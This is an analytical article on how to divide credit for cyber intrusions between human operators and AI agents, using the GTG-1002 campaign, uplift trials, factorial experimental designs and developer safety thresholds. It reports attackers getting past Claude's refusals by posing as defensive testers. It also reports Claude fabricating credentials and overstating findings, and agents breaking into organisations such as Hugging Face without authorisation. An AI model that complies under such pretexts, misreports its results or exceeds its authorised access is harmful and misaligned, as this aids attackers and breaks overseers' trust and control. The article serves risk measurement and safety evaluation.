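# Attributing credit for intrusion success between human operators and AI agents

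## What it means to credit a person or an AI agent with an intrusion

Intruders increasingly use AI agents to break into computer systems. An agent here is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. The operator is the person who sets the goal, supervises the agent or intervenes in its work. Attributing credit for an intrusion means asking how much of its success is due to the operator, how much to the agent, and how much to the combination. The answer helps in judging, for example, whether a new model would make a novice dangerous or only save an expert time.

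The best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on technical steps, in a campaign it detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

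The operators began by entering a target. The scaffold they had built, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, split each attack into small technical jobs for many Claude sessions. The operators stepped in again at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take. In one example from Anthropic, human review took two to ten minutes, alongside one to four hours of agent activity. In another, a database extraction, review took five to twenty minutes, alongside two to six hours of agent activity. In a shorter web post of the same title, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

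### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic inferred the figure from the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. The company could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may well omit hours that the operators spent outside Claude building the scaffold or choosing targets.

Anthropic has also described Claude's share of the work in more than one way. Its full report attributes 80 to 90 percent of tactical work to Claude, while its web post attributes 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the mismatch at the time. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave the clearest version to Congress in December 2025. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI,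 and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and in the remaining tasks people reviewed its output and directed it. Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

The human share of an operation depends on the unit used to measure it. Measured by time, it is between 1 and 14 percent in the two worked examples. Measured by number of actions, it is far smaller, since humans made four to six decisions while the AI made thousands of requests at the peak alone. (The web post first said thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) Measured by "total effort", Anthropic's phrase, it is 10 to 20 percent. All three could be fair descriptions of the same operation.

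A tally of work also includes work that came to nothing, so a command that yields a made-up password counts as much as one that gives access to a server. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, claiming to have credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham testified that the operators therefore had to spend more time checking results.

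Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get these models to comply in ways nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, saw nothing new in the methods and, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected further complaints, including that Anthropic had not named one of the tools involved and that little in the report could be verified. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people so that regulators would suppress open-source models.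 MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but it draws on published reporting and so adds no independent check.

The complaint about evidence was fair, but the disbelief about autonomy has held up less well. In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report still found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its production infrastructure that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. That account came from the victim, which had no model of its own to promote in the incident. Anthropic's *Detecting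 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

One objection applies whether or not the 80 to 90 percent figure is accurate. Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have had more successes with traditional methods that involved people more. In remarks published by PC Gamer, Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise said that such tools speed things up and probably lower labour costs without meaningfully changing the threat. Both points concern the difference the AI made, which cannot be determined from its share of the work.

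### Doing the work and making the difference

Crediting a person or an AI agent with an intrusion, in the causal sense, means claiming that the intrusion would have been less likely without them. Having done a larger share of the work makes that claim slightly more likely to be true.

A human operator who makes only one decision in a thousand can be indispensable if the intrusion depends on that decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and GTG-1002 got around this training through role-play, with its members posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were running defensive tests. The role-play was probably a tiny part of the total effort, but if it had failed, Claude would presumably have refused, and there would have been no campaign of this kind.

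Graham told Congress that the attack still fundamentally required a human at various decision points, which is true in the sense that the process stopped at the approval gates and waited. If the operators approved everything the agent proposed, the approvals added nothing to the chance of success, because an automatic "yes" would have worked equally well. But if they threw out fabricated credentials and steered the agent away from dead ends, those few minutes of work may have saved the operation. Anthropic published no count of refusals or redirections, so the four to six decisions are consistent with either case.

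The same ambiguity applies to the agent. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and The Stack noted that off-the-shelf software for automating such tools is easy to find. A group might compromise four of thirty targets with an agent running 90 percent of the commands. If the same people would also have compromised four using ordinary scripts, the agent made no difference to their success, however much labour it saved. If they would have compromised none, all four successes depended on the agent, even though its share of the work is still 90 percent.

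Some evidence from real attackers also suggests that counting actions is a poor way to assign credit. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of attack techniques for which an account used Claude correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attributed the difference to GTG-1002's scaffold, which chained the techniques into one operation. The score combines judgements about the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, so it does not measure what would have happened without Claude. Anthropic later made a related observation about autonomy, reporting that a human had directed every step in several of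 the most serious compromises it found in 2026.

The share of the work each party did should also be kept separate from the difference each made to the outcome, because only the shares of work must add up to 100 percent. If only the operator could persuade the model to take part in the attack, and only the model could write the exploit, then removing either one would have made the intrusion fail, so each made the whole difference. Credit cannot be expressed as "90 percent AI, 10 percent human" without a rule for dividing what the two achieved jointly.

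People who do the same work can bear different degrees of responsibility for the result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. Each supporter casts one vote in both elections. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this vote decided the result. At 6–5, any supporter of the winner could have changed the outcome alone, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the responsibility is 1/6.

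Blame is a further question because it depends on what a party knew. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a definition in which a party's degree of blame is roughly the degree of responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it knew at the time. GTG-1002's operators knew that they were attacking, but they had told Claude that it was helping with a defensive test. So the operators could deserve nearly all the blame for an intrusion in which the model made nearly all the difference. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) criticises existing attribution methods because they tend to lay disproportionate blame on whoever contributes more. Better logs would not help much. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a trace of who contributed what cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement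 shaped by AI causes harm.

Here, crediting a person or an AI agent with an intrusion means saying that they made the difference to whether it succeeded, which is a question for experiments. Who did the work and who is to blame are separate questions. Logs can provide much of the evidence about who did the work, and blame is a matter for law and ethics.

### Why one incident seldom settles it

The difference an AI makes is usually called uplift, meaning the gain in an outcome from adding AI to what a person already has. Graham's written testimony defines it by comparison with attempting the same thing without a model, and Anthropic's 2026 definition likewise compares harm with AI to harm without it. That comparison is difficult for GTG-1002, which attacked its targets with Claude. Nobody observed the same people attacking the same organisations in the same weeks without Claude, or the scaffold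 running without humans at the approval gates.

This difficulty is general, and *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) explains it with a parent who wonders whether childcare will make a child readier for school. The child either goes or stays at home, so no one can measure the effect on that one child. Researchers can measure the average effect in a population, for example as the probability of a good outcome with childcare minus the probability without it. Credit for intrusions is also an average effect. It is the success rate over many attempts with the operator (or the agent) taking part, minus the rate over comparable attempts without that participant.

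An average like this is better evidence about the future than about the past. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) distinguishes the "effects of causes" from the "causes of effects" using the example of Ann, who has a headache. Trials on other people bear on whether aspirin would help her, which is a question about the effects of a cause. They bear only indirectly on whether the aspirin she took cured her, which is a question about the cause of an effect. John Stuart Mill warned in 1843 that inferring the causes of effects is generally harder, but according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), his warning has largely gone unheeded.

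Suppose an agent alone gets into 30 of 100 targets, and the same agent with an operator gets into 40. On average, the operator adds ten percentage points. At least 10 of the 40 successes must have needed the operator, because the agent alone could have managed no more than 30 of them. But all 40 may have needed the operator, if the operator caused the agent to fail on all 30 targets it would have gotten into alone. The chance that the operator was decisive in a randomly chosen success is therefore anywhere between 25 and 100 percent.

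The average effect in this example is the same whether the operator rescues 10 targets and spoils none or rescues 40 and spoils 30. *Causal quartets* (2023) presents graphs showing how very different individual effects can produce the same average. Anyone deciding when an operator should step in would want to know which of the two cases is true.

An incident occasionally settles part of the question. If an agent drove the Hugging Face intrusion from end to end, its success can't be credited to an operator's steering, although people still built the system and started it. Most cases require repeated trials, so researchers need targets they can reset. One such target is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security exercise in which a contestant recovers a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Another is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or agents can safely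 attempt a multi-step attack. With either, researchers can give the same task to a human alone, an agent alone, and a human directing an agent, as often as the budget allows.

They also allow intrusion success to be defined strictly, as reaching a target state fixed in advance, such as capturing the flag or controlling a named machine. This strictness is useful for agents because one that reports a made-up credential, as Claude did to GTG-1002's operators, scores nothing on a task that requires the correct string.

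## The four conditions and the comparisons they allow

An experiment on credit for intrusions varies whether an operator takes part and whether an agent does, which gives four conditions. This is a two-by-two factorial design, which medical researchers also use to study two treatments at once. In the Physicians' Health Study, for example, more than ten thousand people took either aspirin or a placebo and, separately, either beta-carotene or a placebo.

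The table gives a hypothetical success rate for each condition. The calculations that follow start from these numbers.

| | No agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No operator** | p0 = 0.02 | pA = 0.40 |
| **Operator** | pH = 0.10 | pHA = 0.55 |

An automatic script, with neither an operator nor an agent, succeeds in 2 percent of intrusion attempts. A person with ordinary tools but no AI succeeds in 10 percent. The agent succeeds in 40 percent alone and 55 percent when the person directs it.

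### Success rates as potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the result an attempt would have under a given condition, whether or not anyone runs it under that condition. Each attempt at a task has four potential outcomes, one for each condition. Let Yᵢ(h, a) be the outcome of attempt i, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, where h is 1 if an operator takes part and 0 if not, and a is 1 if an agent takes part and 0 if not. Then pHA is the average of Yᵢ(1, 1) over all attempts. Similarly, pA is the average of Yᵢ(0, 1), pH is the average of Yᵢ(1, 0), and p0 is the average of Yᵢ(0, 0). *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for $2^2$ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (Lu, 2017) defines the four rates this way for any two-by-two experiment with a yes-or-no result.

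Researchers see only one of the four outcomes for each attempt, so they assign attempts to conditions at random and use the success rate in each condition to estimate its average. All four averages must cover the same tasks, because if the agent gets easier tasks than the human, pA minus pH partly measures the difference in task difficulty.

The definitions also rest on two assumptions set out in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012). One is that the result of an attempt depends only on its own condition, not on what happened in other attempts. This assumption failed in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), when one AI model used progress that another model had already made on a target. Resetting the target before every attempt prevents this.

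The other assumption is that there are no hidden versions of a treatment. If the agent works untouched in some "agent alone" runs but someone rescues it without saying so in others, pA is an average over an unspecified mixture. This assumption is much harder to satisfy, because people do so much of the work that makes an agent run.

### What each comparison measures

The four rates give the following comparisons.

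| Comparison | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Human's effect without an agent | pH − p0 | 0.08 |
| Agent's effect without an operator | pA − p0 | 0.38 |
| Uplift | pHA − pH | 0.45 |
| Operator effect | pHA − pA | 0.15 |
| Agent against human | pA − pH | 0.30 |
| Human and agent against neither | pHA − p0 | 0.53 |
| Human and agent against the better of the two alone | pHA − max(pH, pA) | 0.15 |
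| Interaction contrast | pHA − pH − pA + p0 | 0.07 |

Uplift is the change in success from adding the agent to a human operator, and the operator effect is the change from adding the operator to the agent. The agent-against-human comparison replaces the operator with the agent. It equals uplift minus the operator effect (0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30), so any two of these three numbers determine the third. The interaction contrast is how much the agent's effect grows when an operator is present, here from 0.38 to 0.45. Whether two contributions reinforce each other can depend on the scale used.

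Augmentation and synergy are yes-or-no descriptions of the same rates. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the human with AI doing better than the human alone, and synergy as the human with AI doing better than either alone. The running example has both, since the combined rate of 0.55 exceeds both 0.10 and 0.40. Synergy is the harder test because the gain over the better of the two alone equals the smaller of uplift and the operator effect, so both must be positive.

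One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows that augmentation can occur without synergy. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. The AI's help improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but there was no synergy, because they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. In a bird classification task with the same design, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, which is synergy. Comparing the combined result only with people working alone would make both tasks look like successes, and the hotel reviews the greater one (14 points against 9).

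Medical trials often compare everyone who received treatment A with everyone who did not, ignoring treatment B, which statisticians call an analysis "at the margins". For the operator, this gives 0.115, the average of 0.08 (the human's effect without an agent) and 0.15 (the operator effect). *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* (White, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) explains that this average is a biased estimate of both effects when the two treatments interact. The average can still help divide credit, but someone deciding whether to put a person in charge of an agent needs the 0.15, which comes from comparing individual cells, or "inside the table".

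### What a study loses when it omits a condition

Few studies of intrusion run all four conditions, and uplift trials usually have two. RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted security challenges. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that on the easiest full attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing a full attack were not statistically significant. The trial estimated pH and pHA but had no condition in which the AI worked alone.

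A trial like that cannot show whether the operator helps or hinders the agent. Suppose it finds the running example's success rates of 0.10 without the agent and 0.55 with it, an uplift of 0.45. If the agent alone would have succeeded 40 percent of the time, the operator raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but if it would have succeeded 70 percent of the time, the operator lowered it by 15 points. The trial's data would be the same in both cases, however many participants it had.

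RAND later ran the same challenges with an agent, but the result doesn't fill the gap. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with models current in April 2026, and it solved every challenge in under an hour. Participants in the earlier trial had almost never completed the harder ones, even with AI chatbots and eight hours. The agent had newer models and could run commands itself, so the difference between the two studies combines the operator effect with the effect of better technology.

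An agent-alone condition is usually the easiest to add because it requires no participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices without. Testing the models alone also let the researchers report that assisted novices often came close to the models' own accuracy or passed it.

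Other studies leave out the human-alone condition. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent 33 deliberately vulnerable systems to break into. The agent solved 21 percent alone and 64 percent when a person split the work into smaller tasks, an operator effect of 43 points for the weaker models of 2024. Without a human-alone score, we can't tell whether the agent helped the person. If the person could have solved 30 percent alone, the pair showed synergy, but if the person could have solved 80 percent, the agent was a hindrance.

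Direct contests between people and agents don't test a person working with an agent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several agents found vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, a configuration of the researchers' own ARTEMIS scaffold, outscored nine of the ten people. This is good evidence about replacing a professional with an agent on that network and under that scoring system, but it doesn't show whether a professional directing ARTEMIS would have found more than either did alone.

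A study can also run a condition on only some of the tasks. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested agents on 17 new challenges from a live university contest. The best agent solved 12. Its developers then retried the five failures with a person steering and solved two more, raising the total from 71 to 82 percent. This procedure could not have lowered the score, because the person did not work on the 12 challenges that the agent had already solved. The agent also did not get an extra unaided try at the five failures, so part of the gain could have come from trying again.

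### What belongs in the "neither" condition

The condition with no operator and no agent can still produce intrusions, since attackers had automatic tools long before they had AI agents. Researchers leave this condition out most often, perhaps because they assume nothing would happen. A natural choice for it is an unsupervised scripted scanner, with no AI model, that looks for known weaknesses and tries standard attacks on them. The scanner must meet the same standard of success as the other conditions, so reporting a weakness without breaking in does not count.

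Such a script might do well on some tasks. For the 11 most realistic systems in their benchmark, Gioacchini and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities for which a widely used open-source framework already contained a working attack, so a script that tried those attacks in turn might capture some of the flags. Lin and colleagues found that the agents with older scaffolds mostly reported the kind of weakness that a scanner finds, which raises the question of how much the AI added. Nobody ran a standard scanner as a competitor, and it might have found little, because the university already scanned its network every month with a commercial product and had deadlines for fixing what turned up.

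Baseline names can be misleading. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares its agent, which succeeded in 84 percent of attempts, with a system called Script Kiddie, which succeeded in 49 percent. The name is slang for an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs, but the system is also built on a language model. The comparison is therefore between two scaffolds, and both belong in the agent column.

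Assuming that p0 is zero does not affect uplift, the operator effect, the comparison of agent with human, or the test for synergy, because none of them involves p0. It does change the other comparisons. In the running example, it raises the human's effect without an agent from 0.08 to 0.10 and the agent's from 0.38 to 0.40, and it lowers the interaction contrast from 0.07 to 0.05. These errors are small only because the script rarely succeeded. If it had succeeded 10 percent of the time, the person working without an agent would have added nothing to it, but assuming zero would have credited that person with all 10 percentage points.

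Researchers may also define "neither" as no attack. Then p0 is zero, and pH minus p0 compares a person attacking with nobody attacking. Both definitions are legitimate, but pH minus p0 measures something different under each, so researchers should state which one they use.

### Removing one operator function at a time

An operator effect of 0.15 combines the effects of everything the operator does, which can include choosing targets, planning, correcting errors, restarting stalled runs and checking results. To separate these functions, an ablation study starts with the full team and removes one function at a time. If the success rate falls from 0.55 to 0.47 when the operator may no longer correct errors, then error correction adds 0.08 to the success rate of a team that has everything else.

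Removing a function means putting some default in its place, and the result depends on the default. Without an operator to check results, the team might accept everything the agent reports, or the agent might check its own work. Without an operator to choose targets, the agent might choose, or a random draw might. (A study that names a single target in advance has already made the choice and cannot test it.)

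The main weakness of ablation is that one function can substitute for another. Suppose success falls from 0.55 to 0.53 if the operator stops either correcting errors or restarting runs, but to 0.43 if the operator stops doing both. Restarting runs recovers most of the success lost to uncorrected errors, and vice versa. Ablation would value each function at 0.02, although together they are worth 0.12. When two functions are useful only together, ablation counts their benefit twice, because removing either one loses all of it. For example, checking results may be useless to an operator who cannot then correct the errors.

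A factorial design avoids both mistakes by running every combination of functions, four in this case. Correcting errors adds 0.02 when the operator can also restart runs but 0.10 (from 0.43 to 0.53) when the operator can't. However, a full factorial design for five functions requires 32 conditions, while an ablation study requires six, counting the full team.

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the combinations, and *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) shows how to analyse one using potential outcomes. A standard half-size version for five functions has 16 conditions. Running only a subset makes some effects impossible to separate. In this version, the interaction between any two functions can't be distinguished from the interaction among the other three. Researchers who expect complicated interactions among three or more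 functions should probably test fewer functions and run all the combinations.

One of the rescued challenges in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied would have suited an ablation. The agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display its environment lacked. A person with relevant experience then stepped in three times, to change the approach, to supply a file that a firewall had blocked, and to suggest reading more of the program's code, and the agent did the rest. All three interventions may have been necessary, or only one. Rerunning the challenge without each in turn would help show which.

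Researchers can also start with the agent alone and add one function. Lin and colleagues did something close to this with four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the agent hints at five levels of detail, and it found each vulnerability with at least one level of hint. They concluded that the agent had trouble recognising where to look, not carrying out the attack. If so, target selection would be a valuable function for an operator to add. The evidence is thin because the agent had only one run at each level. It found one flaw with strong and weak hints but missed it with medium ones, which could easily be chance.

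### The human work inside "agent alone"

Even in the agent-alone condition, people write the task description, build the scaffold, grant permissions and decide when a run ends. The condition therefore measures how an agent performs without an operator during the attempt, not without any human help.

The scaffold alone can greatly change the result. In the university test, GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a third scaffold, CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, while ARTEMIS met no refusals using some of the same models. The rate pA therefore describes the combination of a model and a scaffold.

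The stopping rule also affects these comparisons. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, whereas the people had ten hours. An instruction to keep going might have raised the agents' scores. The gain would count towards the operator effect if an operator gave the instruction, but towards pA if it were written into the scaffold.

People may also help during a run that counts as autonomous. In RAND's follow-up, someone worked around processes that had hung, which is a limited form of the restarting that an operator does. In the university test, a researcher watched each agent throughout and could shut it down, and IT staff approved suspicious actions that the network's defences would normally have blocked. Safety monitoring need not affect the result if the watcher can only end a run and the study counts an ended run as a failure. The IT staff's approvals,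 however, made the network easier to attack than it would normally be.

A study can deal with most of this by fixing the human work before the first run and keeping it the same with and without an operator. Tang and colleagues gave their agents the same challenge information as the human contestants, allowed up to three attempts per challenge, and ended each attempt when the agent produced a valid flag or used up a set budget. If some human help is unavoidable, researchers can cap the number of interventions per run and log each one. An agent that receives even a few interventions is not working alone, so the report should give the number actually used.

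Studies also need to record which versions of the model and scaffold they used, since both change quickly. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. It lists standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure among the emerging solutions to the problems these researchers face.

Medicine has reporting rules for factorial experiments, and intrusion studies could adopt most of them. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to name the factors and their levels, state which groups they will compare, and report the interaction with its margin of uncertainty. It also asks them to say whether each effect applies with or without the other treatment. An intrusion study would therefore say whether "the effect of the operator"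 is the 0.15 that a person adds to an agent or the 0.08 that a person adds to a script. Medical researchers seem to neglect this item, since Kahan and colleagues could find no good published example and had to adapt two.

Their checklist also calls for the results of every group, alongside the main comparisons. If an intrusion study publishes all four success rates and the number of attempts behind each, readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

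## Choosing what to compare against for misuse and for autonomy

Researchers measure a contribution against a baseline, so they can't state its size without naming the baseline. For example, "the agent added 45 points" is incomplete without saying what the person would have used instead. A "no agent" baseline can mean anything from no tools at all to last year's AI model, and a "no operator" baseline can mean an idle machine or a novice who starts the agent and walks away.

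### Alternatives to the agent

The operator in the running example succeeds 55 percent of the time with the agent. The table gives hypothetical success rates for the same operator using something else instead.

| What the person has instead of the agent | Success rate | Uplift from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Web search and standard hacking tools | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Last year's AI model | 0.30 | 0.25 |
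| The best freely downloadable model | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The agent and the person are the same in every row, but someone could correctly report an uplift of either 54 points or 5.

A person with no tools is the least informative baseline, because hardly any real attacker works that way. Using this baseline means crediting the AI with help that a search engine or a free scanner would have given.

Uplift trials therefore often let the control group use the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the control group could use sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube for eight weeks, while the researchers blocked language models on the laptops and the network. The other group had the same resources plus the models. Among novices with models, 5.2 percent completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The difference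 was not significant.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies a similar baseline to whole attack scenarios. It assumes negligible or no AI use and estimates risk from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. That baseline will presumably become harder to update as fewer attackers work without AI.

A baseline of last year's models changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a CTF exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that they can complete at a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon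 for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as a current one.

Comparing each model with its predecessor can hide a large change. If six releases in a row each raise attackers' success rate by 10 points, each increase looks modest, but the total is 60 points. Using another model as the baseline can also make uplift look smaller in a single comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from one evaluation. If both ratios use the same control group, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 4 is about 1.5.

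Freely downloadable models matter because no one can recall them or cut off a user. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes tests in which 93 percent of an earlier set of models failed at exploit development. In the 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.5 were the two models that completed the harder exploit task. On that task, Opus 4.6 had a large advantage over most of the earlier models but none over a model anyone could download. The two may well differ on other tasks.

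### Alternatives to the operator

The operator's contribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the agent with nobody involved, it has no instruction to attack and usually won't. Suppose it breaks in 1 percent of the time. The operator then gets credit for 54 of the 55 points, mostly for deciding to attack.

In experiments, "agent alone" usually means that the agent receives a one-line instruction stating only the goal. In the running example, pA is 0.40 with this instruction, and the remaining 15 points are the value of everything the operator does after naming the target.

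A novice who only presses start also has to install the software, answer its permission prompts and deal with any refusals. If that novice succeeds 30 percent of the time, an expert operator adds 25 points over the novice. That difference is useful to an employer deciding whom to hire, while the 15-point difference is useful to someone deciding whether to let the agent run unattended.

### Which baseline suits which judgement

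Misuse risk depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. The right baseline is the best alternative each attacker could realistically use. An intelligence agency with its own exploit developers has a much higher pH than a teenager with a search engine, so it has less to gain from the same model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several AI companies now do threat modelling, which means working out which attackers might use a model and how. A threat model can set the baseline if it also lists what each attacker could use instead.

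Autonomy risk concerns what an agent does without human direction. There is no attacker whose alternatives could be subtracted, so pA matters in absolute terms. If attackers who cannot get one model switch to another, withholding the first may prevent little harm. But when an agent escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company, no other model was about to do the same.

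In 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged that its agents had compromised Hugging Face without being told to target it.

The chance that an undirected agent causes an intrusion is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. For example, an agent that tries in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts would cause about 400 intrusions in a million runs. A CTF measures only the success rate, because the agent is instructed to attack. Estimating how often the agent tries requires watching it do ordinary work.

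### What the developers' thresholds compare

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat cyberattacks quite differently from one another.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber among four catastrophic risks that the law should address. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal transparency requirement. That framework sorts model capabilities into tiers.

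The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example of a written baseline. One threshold covers models that would let a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise with each release. The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and has no such baseline. So the policy uses a comparison for misuse and an absolute standard for autonomy, although these thresholds cover weapons and sabotage rather than intrusions.

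The policy also allows for "marginal risk" arguments, which hold that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems already pose. If Anthropic goes ahead partly on that basis while the absolute risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must publish an analysis of how its models compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules guard against every developer using the downloadable baseline to justify its own models by pointing to the others'.

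OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for cyber requires "automating", although AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. On that reading, a model could raise pHA far above pH without meeting the threshold, because pA could stay near zero.

The Critical threshold is also about automation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met it. The company explained that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That test doesn't depend on how well attackers do without Astra. The wording allows a person to set the goal, so the closest baseline is the one-line instruction.

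OpenAI's safeguards fit this reading. A model that reaches High may not be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Most misuse by outsiders begins after release, but an autonomous agent can do damage before then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and that the company was rewriting the framework. Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists cyber offence and loss of control under separate headings.

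Google DeepMind combines the two standards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which covers versions 2 and 3 of the company's framework, its misuse thresholds describe how a model could "uplift" people or autonomously carry out actions that lead to severe harm. Only the uplift standard needs a baseline. The institute noted that the framework omits details of how Google DeepMind identifies its thresholds. The institute also describes a stricter test, used by Meta, which depends on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That implies a comparison with everything else attackers could get, including rival models, so two equally dangerous models on the market at once might both fall short of the threshold.

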